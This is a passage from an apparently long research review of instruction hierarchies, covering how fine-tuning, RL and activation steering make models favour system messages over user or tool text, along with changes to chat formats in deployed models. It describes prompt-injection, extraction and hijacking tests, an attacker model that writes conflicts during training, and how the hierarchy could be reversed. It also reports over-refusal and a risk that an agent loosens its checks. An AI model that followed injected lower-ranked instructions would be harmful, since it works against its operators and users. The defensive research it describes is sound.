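| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Initial data | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
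| Symmetric data | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the initial data had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appear. The model had seemed to learn a good deal about roles, but its answers hardly changed when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples.

To remove this shortcut, they added examples with the two messages swapped, so the type of task no longer indicated which message to obey. This is the symmetric data in the table, and it raised resistance on every test.

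The model trained on symmetric data had a different weakness. It often followed the user's message instead of the system message when Wang and colleagues put a few harmless sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the task in the system message. In a test where the model's next token showed which message it followed, the first added sentence cut success from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences had much less effect when they came after the task.

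Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of distance separately from that of wording. In one test they inserted only blank tokens before the task. In another they left the text alone and changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. In both, the further the task appeared to be from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model was relying on closeness to the start, which is consistent with the probes by Ye and colleagues, in which early text resembled system text regardless of its tag.

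### Making the role easier to detect

Wang and colleagues suspect that models adopt these shortcuts because the role markers are a weak signal. A conversation contains only a few marker tokens, and pretraining data includes little text in that format. Training the markers' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input) made little difference.

Changing the position numbers worked better. If the last system token has number k, the first user token would normally have number k + 1. Wang and colleagues numbered it

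k + 1 + d

and continued counting from there, with d set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same, but the gap separates all the system text from all the user text. They fine-tuned with this numbering and compared the results with ordinary SFT on the initial data.

| Test | Llama 3, ordinary | Llama 3, with gap | Gemma 2, ordinary | Gemma 2, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
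| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also made the models less sensitive to sentences inserted before the task. Llama's accuracy on harmless inputs stayed within two points of its score after ordinary SFT. Adding training examples with inserted sentences also helped, but Wang and colleagues expect that approach to lead to an endless search for new shortcuts.

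A good score after retraining a hierarchy may therefore reflect a rule about position or topic. If so, the new ranking may disappear when a developer adds a new opening paragraph to the system prompt. The experiments cover only the case where user text is never an instruction, so they do not show whether a position gap would help a model that should usually obey its user.

### Giving Gemma 2 a system role

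Gemma 2, unlike Llama 3, came without a system role. Wang and colleagues added one to its chat template and fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter version with the same data and settings as Llama. On the symmetric data, they stopped training when validation loss levelled off. With two examples per step, this took Llama 500 steps (about 1,000 examples) and Gemma 2,000 steps (about 4,000 examples).

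This would be expected if a role is harder to learn when it is added late. Llama had already learned to read a system message during post-training, while Gemma had to learn both the label and its authority.

However, the two models also differ in size, pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. The settings may have suited Llama better, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeated runs. A levelled-off loss also doesn't mean the two models were equally skilled. When both models trained for a full pass through the initial data, Gemma matched or beat Llama on all four attack tests, so its lack of a system role had not left it with weaker role separation.

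It is also doubtful that Llama's existing system role gave it a head start. Before fine-tuning, Llama resisted at most 10% of the attacks in any of the four tests, so the role gave it little protection. A controlled test would post-train two copies of one base model, one with a system role and one without, and count the examples each needs to reach the same score. Even if the missing role caused the whole difference, 4,000 examples is a small amount of data.

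### Conflicts written during training

Guo and colleagues designed their RL dataset, IH-Challenge, to avoid such shortcuts. They kept the tasks easy so that a failure would usually mean the model had handled a conflict between messages badly. A higher-ranked message might require the model to use the word "kiwi", produce valid JSON or keep a PIN secret. A short Python program grades each response, and the grade must remain valid whatever the lower-ranked message contains.

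Some tasks impose one constraint, and others combine two to six. In a third group, the model must find something in a message and report it in a strict format. The last group contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the system message describes as not confidential. The model fails these tasks if it refuses.

Guo and colleagues fixed the higher-ranked message and the grader in advance, and had another model write the conflicting message during training. This attacker proposed a message, a tool tried it on the model being trained and reported whether that model failed, and the attacker revised the message within a limited number of attempts. The model being trained then answered the finished prompt several times, and RL reinforced the answers that passed. The attacker's weights never changed, but its messages became harder because the model it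 tested them on was improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed in some general tasks to protect the trained model's other abilities.

They applied this training to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table gives some of the individual scores.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
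| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Internal test of instructions hidden in tool results | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Correct handling of harmless IH-Challenge requests | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The improvement also persisted against people who could adapt their attacks. Guo and colleagues paid 127 testers to break the models on IH-Challenge tasks. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task on the retrained model. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7% after retraining.

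The retrained model was slightly worse at chat, even though its training included general tasks. Guo and colleagues did not report a control run with the same amount of RL on unrelated tasks, so training on the hierarchy may not have caused the decline.

Another of their comparisons shows a clearer trade-off, with a small gain in obedience to the system message and a much larger loss of usefulness. Without the harmless requests in training, average robustness rose slightly further, from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

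### The pair that did not improve

The unchanged score for conflicts between system and developer messages is relevant to roles that a provider adds later, as OpenAI did with the developer role. If a late role were hard to fit into an existing ranking, the way a model handles conflicts between that role and the nearest older one might be the last thing to change in training.

Guo and colleagues don't explain the score, and other explanations are possible. The model may have learned a general rule to resist users and tools, which would improve both scores involving the user but not the score for conflicts between two trusted messages. Training may also have included few conflicts between system and developer messages. The test may contain ambiguous cases, since it came from conversations that human testers had with earlier models and may have relied on another model to judge the answers.

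Before RL, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.86 on conflicts between the system message and the newer role, the highest of its three conflict scores. It already ranked the newer role below the system message in most test cases, so adding the role late had not prevented the model from learning where it ranked. The result suggests that strengthening one boundary in a hierarchy may leave another unchanged, and that a developer who adds a role should train and test it against every existing role.

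### Training a model to reason about rank

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for the amount of training. Its dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 examples in which the system message sets a constraint that a program can check. In half of them, another model rewrote the user's request to conflict with that constraint. For example, a system message might ask for at least eight highlighted sections while the user asks for no special formatting.

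Zheng and colleagues added a hint to the system message instructing the model to think about how the system and user messages relate and to prioritize the system message. They then ran 600 steps of RL with GRPO, which took 12 to 18 hours on four H100 GPUs for most models. The table shows accuracy on the conflicts in IHEval, a 2025 benchmark of role conflicts.

| Model | Reasoning only | With the hint | After RL, with the hint |
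|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.08% | 34.34% | 57.21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.81% | 46.48% | 63.48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.65% | 47.83% | 66.04% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.15% | 19.98% | 38.28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.08% | 90.96% | 92.50% |

The four smaller models gained between 17 and 23 points from RL. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved. The newest and largest model gained less than two points from RL but almost 20 from the hint alone. It apparently could already rank the messages when prompted to, so a developer may want to try a one-sentence hint in the prompt before paying for training.

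Better general instruction-following, unrelated to rank, accounts for some of the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models only on compatible instructions, the models still achieved between 28% and 44% of the full gain over the hint. Random rewards did not help.

The benefit was smaller for roles that the training left out. VerIH has no tool messages, and Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.25% to 38.66% on conflicts involving tool results. It improved from 40.63% to 84.53% on multi-turn conversations, which were also missing from the training data but involved the same two roles. Like the unchanged score in IH-Challenge, this suggests that models learn which role outranks the other in particular pairs more readily than they learn a general ranking.

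Zheng and colleagues also tried SFT on 60,000 responses from gpt-oss-120b. It matched RL on conflicts, with scores between 62% and 66% for Qwen3-8B, but harmed other abilities. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test was 94% after RL, but between 76% and 79% after SFT with full fine-tuning and 86% after SFT that trained only a small set of added weights. SFT may be quicker for introducing a new tool syntax, but here it did more harm than RL when used to change authority, at least with another model's responses.

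### More levels than the usual four

Two projects from 2026 go beyond system, developer, user and tool. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five levels:

platform rules > developer's system prompt > settings for an individual user > user message > data and tool results.

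They added 12 new special tokens to mark the levels and the response. They also changed how the model reads its input, adding a learned vector for the level to the representation of every token:

E_final(xₜ) = E_token(xₜ) + E_level(hₜ),

where hₜ is the level of token xₜ. Like Wang and colleagues' position gap, this puts information about the role in every word of a message and not only at its edges.

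Training began with SFT on about 10,000 examples to teach the new markers. DPO on about 8,700 pairs of answers followed, with one answer in each conflict obeying the higher level and the other obeying the lower. Bolliger and Jäger modified DPO to demand a bigger preference for the correct answer when the violation is more serious. For a conflict in which level j tries to override level i, counting from 0 at the top, the loss is

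L = −log σ( β·Δr − δ ), with δ = 0.3 · (j − i) · (4 − i).

Here σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1, and Δr measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. The margin δ is 4.8 when a tool result conflicts with the platform's rules and 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's instructions.

Bolliger and Jäger tested all ten pairs of levels with the new markers, then wrote similar conflicts as plain text. The table gives the average share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher level, and how often it refused harmless requests.

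| Stage | New markers | Plain text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| After SFT | 33.2% | 49.3% | 9.2% |
| After SFT and ordinary DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| After SFT and weighted DPO | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates how much the model learned about authority. Before training, it handled the same kinds of conflict much better in plain text, and with the new markers it gave no answer to about half of the prompts. Much of the training taught the model to use the unfamiliar format. The improvement over the plain-text score is about 18 points, close to the gains from VerIH. SFT on the markers did not recover that plain-text score, and the large gain came only when the model trained on conflicts.

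The added vectors mainly prevented over-refusal. In a version with a simpler margin, removing them lowered the conflict score from 71.9% to 67.7% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 57.6%. Without a clear signal of the level, the model seemed to treat any text between the new markers as suspect. Bolliger and Jäger used one model and one run per version, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

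They also trained a version that treated the top three levels as one. When the developer's prompt conflicted with an individual user's settings, this model followed the developer's prompt only 51.1% of the time. It did better on conflicts with the platform's rules, perhaps because it could recognise those rules from their content. This supports the idea that a model trained to separate trusted from untrusted messages may not learn the order within the trusted group.

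The other project avoids retraining by writing the ranks into the prompt. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction a priority number and told the model that the lower number takes priority. Their benchmark has up to 12 levels, and the numbers are shuffled for each problem so that an instruction's position doesn't reveal its rank. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 42.7% of the problems.

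A model fails a problem if it breaks any of the winning instructions, so that score understates how often models follow each one. The coding problems average six winning instructions, and a model that independently followed each one 90% of the time would satisfy all six only 53% of the time. The ranking itself also adds difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions the same and added more levels and conflicts, accuracy on the coding problems fell by 7 to 24 points.

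High-effort reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding problems from 15.5% to 60.9%. Laddha and colleagues found a similar effect when they numbered instructions from 1 to 6. Qwen3.5-9B followed the declared order 72.5% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with it. Models can therefore, to some extent, apply a new ranking given in the prompt, and a developer could change that ranking without retraining the model. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, all the competing instructions were in the same message, so it doesn't show whether models would follow an instruction's number over its role.

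### Changing the winner without changing the weights

An experiment at the University of Illinois suggests why fairly little training can have a large effect. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edited a model's stored computation after it had read the prompt but before it answered. An attention head, one of the components that carry information between tokens, keeps a list of numbers called a value vector for each token. Zeng and colleagues looked for heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the first word of the answer than the system's did. In those heads, they changed the value vectors v to

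(1 + γ₊)·v for the system's instruction, and (1 − γ₋)·v for the user's,

where γ₊ and γ₋ set the strength of the boost and the suppression.

On conflicts from *Control Illusion*, this method raised the share of answers that followed the system message from 6.6% to 85.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.9% to 92.0% in the 70B version. The models had evidently processed the overridden instruction well enough to follow it. Retraining may therefore only need to change the relative weight of two instructions that the model can already follow. However, the method does not teach a hierarchy, because the software has to identify the conflicting instructions and decide which should take priority.

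Zeng and colleagues also used the method against a model's existing preference. They put both instructions in the user message and attributed them to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern, then strengthened the intern's instruction. The share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B followed the chief executive's instruction fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. This comes closest of the experiments here to reversing a ranking, but it reversed a social ranking within the user role and left the model's weights unchanged.

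### Strengthening a ranking and reversing one

Retraining on a few thousand examples, with less than a day of computing, can shift by about 20 percentage points how often a model follows the system message over conflicting instructions. This is some evidence against lock-in. Developers can measure the side effects that appeared, such as over-refusal and slightly worse conversation, and partly control them through their choice of training data.

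These experiments all trained models towards the order that developers already wanted. None trained a model to put the user above the system message, or tool results above the user. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could adapt their method to make a model ignore its higher-ranked instructions, but they did not test this. For that, the grader would have to check the user's constraint instead of the system's, and the rest of the training could stay the same.

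Reversing the role hierarchy might be harder because other training would counteract it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary chat logs and agent records reinforce the hierarchy, even when they weren't designed to, because the models in them nearly always follow their system prompts. A developer who reversed the hierarchy would have to rewrite that data or keep correcting for its influence.

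The two-option model from the theory section gives a rough idea of how the starting point would affect RL. The speed of learning depends on p(1 − p), where p is here the probability that the model follows the lower-ranked instruction. This product is about 0.25 if the model follows each instruction half the time, 0.05 if it follows the system message in 95% of conflicts, and 0.01 if it does so in 99%. RL would start more slowly on a model with a well-trained hierarchy, but the model would still produce the opposite behaviour often enough for RL to reinforce it. This suggests that reversal should be possible and that supervised examples could speed it up.

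In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models usually followed a later message over a system message at the start. After RL on VerIH, the 8B model went from failing most of IHEval's conflict cases to passing most of them, so the training reversed the model's usual preference rather than strengthening it. However, the system message came before the user's request in the training examples, and the hint stated which one should take priority. The model may have learned to favour the earlier message, or to apply the hint, without giving the system label any more authority. Since Qwen3's template accepts a system message later in the conversation, researchers could test these explanations by moving it there and leaving out the hint.

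## The record of deployed systems

Developers have changed their models' conventions several times since 2023, and their documentation gives the dates and sometimes the reasons. Some changes affect the tokens the model reads, while others affect only the interface that customers' software uses to send messages to the developer's servers. A developer can change either without changing the other, and for most commercial models only the interface is public.

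### OpenAI: ChatML, the developer role and Harmony

OpenAI released documentation for ChatML in March 2023 and announced five months later that it would stop documenting changes to its format. In those five months, according to *Chat Templates*, ChatML largely became the default for open-weight models. The documented version handled only text, had no instruction hierarchy and did not fully support reasoning or tools. OpenAI added these features to its own models without publishing how they worked, so other developers extended ChatML in their own ways.

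OpenAI then renamed a role, telling developers in its documentation to use "developer" messages instead of "system" messages for o1, a reasoning model, starting with the version of 17 December 2024. In *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a company representative said the two kinds of message were compatible in both directions and referred readers to the role hierarchy in OpenAI's May 2024 guidelines for model behaviour. One customer concluded that the names were synonyms for the time being. Another later got an error when using a system message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide still uses the new name in its examples for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

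OpenAI published a full format again in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss with Harmony. According to OpenAI, Harmony's channels are meant to indicate who should see each message, and the format as a whole lets the model call tools in the middle of its reasoning and show users a plan before it acts. OpenAI also designed the format to resemble the Responses API, an interface its customers already used. Much of ChatML remains in Harmony. Each message still has a start marker, a role and an end marker. The labels "user" and "assistant" mean what they meant in 2023, but "system" is now used for the provider's settings.

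### Gemma: a system role in the fourth generation

Google's open Gemma models went through three generations without a system role. The fourth added one and replaced the turn markers.

| Part of the format | Gemma 1 to 3 (2024–2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | User and model | System, user and model |
| Turn markers | One token to start a turn, one to end it | The same structure with new tokens |
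| Standing instructions | At the start of the first user message | In a system turn |
| Tools | No dedicated tokens | Six tokens to mark declarations, calls and results |
| Reasoning | No dedicated tokens | One token to turn it on, two to mark it |

Google had trained the first generation on the old markers in both SFT and RL, and warned in *Gemma* (2024) that prompts without them would very likely produce worse text. The system role was also missing because of training. In the March 2025 version of *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Google told developers to put system instructions in the user's first message, and an earlier version explained that neither SFT nor RL had included them.

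*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the new tokens but gives no reason for them. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains that the tokens for reasoning and tool calls support agents by separating the model's thinking from its actions. Another token encloses every text value in a tool call so that a quotation mark or bracket inside the value cannot break the call's structure. The documentation of Keras, a machine-learning library, adds that native tokens make structured output more reliable than text delimiters do. That may justify the tool tokens, but it does not explain why Google replaced the old turn markers, which were already special tokens.

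Gemma 4 learned to use a system role even though the three previous generations of Gemma had none. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models and found that moving an instruction into the system message increased its influence most in Gemma 4 31B. Google also kept some of the old format, and still calls the assistant's role "model", although most other developers call it "assistant".

### Anthropic: changes to an interface

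Anthropic has not disclosed its chat template, so the public record mostly covers its interface. In 2023, customers sent Claude a single block of text in which they labelled each turn "Human:" or "Assistant:". Anthropic later moved to an interface that accepts a list of labelled messages and converts them into the model's input. Customers had to rewrite their code, but the model's input may have stayed much the same.

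Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill, a feature that let customers write the beginning of the assistant's reply, such as the opening bracket of a JSON list, and have Claude continue from there. This was an easy way to control the output format. From Claude 4.6 onwards, a request that ends with an assistant message returns an error, and customers have to use system instructions or a separate setting for structured output.

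Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break code written for Opus 5:

- Customers can't turn thinking off.
- They can't force the model to call a tool.
- A stored block of thinking works only with the model and conversation that produced it.
- Some versions of the computer-use tools no longer work.

The first three also apply to Claude Fable 5.1. On that model, Anthropic still lets customers allow or forbid tool calls, and it offers a strict mode that guarantees arguments match the declared form. Opus 5.5 also now returns text between tool calls in thinking blocks that are empty by default. This change causes no error, but an application that displayed the text as a progress report may show nothing.

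None of this shows what Claude's weights can do, because a company may block a type of request for safety or product design reasons even if the model handles it well.

### Qwen: the same markers in different models

Alibaba kept its turn markers from one generation of Qwen to the next. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the same start and end markers for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B. These models have different numbers of parameters, so the newer one cannot simply be the older one after more training. Alibaba trained a different set of weights to use the same markers, although it could have chosen new markers.

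The persistence of the turn markers is weak evidence that the weights lock in the format. Alibaba may have kept the markers because its training data and its customers' software already used them, or because they worked well enough. It did change the format inside the turns. Unlike Qwen2.5, Qwen3 has a thinking mode that encloses its reasoning in a marked block.

### New base models and continued training

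To introduce a new convention, a developer can keep training a model that uses the old one, or restart post-training from a base model. Only continued training tests whether the old convention is hard to train out.

OpenAI and Google both introduced their new open formats with new base models, so neither had to retrain a finished chat model to replace its old template. OpenAI used the Harmony tokenizer throughout gpt-oss's training, including pretraining, so the vocabulary had places for the new markers from the beginning. Google built the Gemma 4 chat models from newly pretrained ones and trained the 12-billion-parameter version from scratch with a new design for images and sound. It is unclear from the public documentation which method the companies used for o1's developer role and the changes to Claude, or whether they needed any retraining.

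The record is good evidence that developers can change a convention between generations, but it gives almost no information about how much compute it would take to change one in an existing model. The use of new base models also doesn't show that retraining the old ones would have failed. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, far too much to use just to change a turn marker. Zheng and colleagues used at most 72 H100-hours for most of the models they retrained to follow the system message, though those models were much smaller and kept their templates. Developers pretrain new models mainly to improve their abilities. Changing the format then adds little training, because post-training has to teach the base model some chat format anyway.

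Some habits of deployed models persist despite the models' settings. The larger Gemma 4 models occasionally open a reasoning channel when the user has turned thinking off. Google recommends adding an empty channel to the prompt, and to the training examples when fine-tuning these models on data without reasoning. Similarly, the gpt-oss models tend to call a file-editing tool that the harness has not declared. Mavrin supplied the missing tool, borrowing it from OpenAI's Codex, and the failures stopped. In both cases, people changed the input or the software because that was easier than retraining the model. With these workarounds, the habits may remain for years without anyone finding out how hard they would be to remove.

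### Software that expects a format

A new model may have learned its format perfectly and still fail because the surrounding software is built for a different one. Parsers, the programs that divide a model's output into reasoning, tool calls and answers, are especially sensitive to this. In *Fix*, a correction proposed on Hugging Face, the user ilayt describes a Gemma 4 template that left out the start of the model's turn after a tool result. Without that opening, the model did not write its usual reasoning markers. The parser in vLLM, a program for running open models, then failed to detect the boundary, and raw reasoning leaked into the output. The correction changed the template and involved no training.

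The withdrawal of prefill broke client code in a less obvious way. *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that sessions with two Claude 4.6 models in the coding tool Antigravity ran normally for several turns and then failed. The user spent 130 credits without getting a useful result. The likely cause was that Antigravity sometimes put an assistant message last when it rebuilt the conversation. Older Claude models would have accepted that message as a prefill.

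Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from 2 April, describes how a library for building agents was updated to handle the same change. If a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill, the library adds a user message after it. Applications that use the library avoid the error without changing their own code. However, the update doesn't restore the function of prefill, because the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the one that the customer began.

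Stored conversations can also depend on a particular model. If a customer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, Opus cannot read Fable's thinking blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface leaves these blocks out of the request to Opus, does not charge for them, and uses them again if the customer returns to Fable. The blocks are permanently lost only if the customer's own code deletes them. A customer may not notice the switch, because an automatic router or a fallback after a refusal can change the model.

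A difference in evaluation software can look like a difference in model ability. Mavrin notes that Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral, scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified with its developer's harness but 56.4% with the generic one on the public leaderboard. The two harnesses may differ in more than format, so format may not explain the whole gap. Someone choosing a model from the leaderboard could still underrate one whose conventions the generic harness does not support.

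Much of the industry handles these differences by translating between formats. Customers' software sends messages in a fairly standard form, and each model's template converts them to that model's format. Hugging Face encourages developers to publish their templates alongside their models for this reason. Translation makes it easier to switch models, but it can lose information. When Mavrin wrote a harness for gpt-oss in early 2026, the available server programs all converted Harmony to one of OpenAI's more general interfaces, and none could define tools in Harmony's own form. As software relies more on such translation, its developers have less reason to support a format directly.

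### Converting training data to one format

Fine-tuning datasets have the same problem, because each one records conversations and tool calls in the format its creators used. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four successive stages: mathematics, web search, online shopping support and instruction following. The formats in their tool-use data included code snippets, different JSON layouts and task-specific markup. They converted everything to Qwen3's tool-call template and discarded examples they could not parse.

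Developers have two reasons to use a single format. A model that has to learn several ways of writing the same operation gets less training on each, and it may transfer less from one task to another. A single format also lets one parser and one harness serve every task. These incentives can spread a template well beyond the company that wrote it, as researchers convert old data to match the model they are using and then publish new data in the same format.

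The experiments compared training methods, not formats, so they do not test the first reason. The shared syntax was not enough to preserve the skills that used it. After the shopping stage, the model's score on a search test fell from 45.2 to 14.6, although both stages used the same tool-call template. The score recovered to 33.5 after training on instruction following.

Wang and colleagues also observed the sampling limit from the theory section. The base model did not make structured tool calls, so they used SFT to teach the format before RL. When they skipped SFT and ran RL directly on search, the share of responses in a valid format fell.

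Software can now do much of the work of converting data to a new format. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The team converted 30 public datasets to its own format and accepted about 16.6 million examples. When a general converter handled 90% or less of a sample, a coding agent wrote a small program for that dataset, with up to three attempts to make it work. In one set of 96,050 coding conversations, the general converter produced no valid examples, while the agent's program recovered 86,842. People had to approve any change to the rules for accepting examples, partly because an agent might loosen the rules instead of repairing the data.

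Poor conversion had already left early training data with calls to undeclared tools and tool names that did not match their declarations, and the resulting model often called tools that did not exist. The team then added checks on every call and rejected examples that contained markers from other developers' formats, including Harmony and the DeepSeek and Kimi formats.

Some borrowed conventions have no distinctive marker. Text generated by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash often referred to a "desired oververbosity" level, although the conversation contained no such instruction. These references appeared in 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of the team's synthetic data. A convention can therefore pass from one model to another through generated text, even when the second model starts from a new base model.

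### Training on nine combinations of formats

The K2 Team standardised the structure of its data but deliberately varied the format. During mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, it presented tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown. The model wrote its calls in JSON, XML or a version of XML that also stated data types, which gave nine combinations. XML and Markdown were each used for 40% of the definitions, and ordinary XML for half of the calls.

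The team aimed to teach the model what tools mean "rather than overfitting to a particular syntax". For search and general tool use, they also varied tool names, argument names and order, descriptions, result layouts and how the model submits a final answer. A model trained on this data has to read each new schema because it can't rely on one memorized set of calls.

Because training had already covered Markdown, XML and JSON, the team could wait until afterwards to choose a default format for tool definitions by token count. It chose Markdown, which used about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on its data, while XML used 15.2% fewer. Markdown's savings reached about 48% for small tools and fell to about 7% for definitions longer than 1,000 tokens.

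The flexibility made the template more complicated. Early versions of the shorter formats left out information from the original definitions. One airline reservation tool stored its definition of a passenger separately, and that definition never reached the model. So the model sometimes wrote "date_of_birth" where the software required "dob", and had to retry after an error. Correcting the template raised accuracy on BFCL's single-turn tests from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of formats. Without that correction, the errors could have looked like a failure to learn the new syntax. The team eventually had to build what it calls a small compiler to convert the definitions accurately.

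*K2-Horizon* does not compare these models with otherwise identical ones trained on a single format. The controlled evidence that mixed formats help comes from Liu and colleagues' tool experiments, where the benefit was mostly limited to formats in the training data and close variants. Similarly, K2-Horizon's largest model still showed weaknesses with unfamiliar harness formats when evaluated after mid-training and RL, and the team used a final round of SFT to address them.
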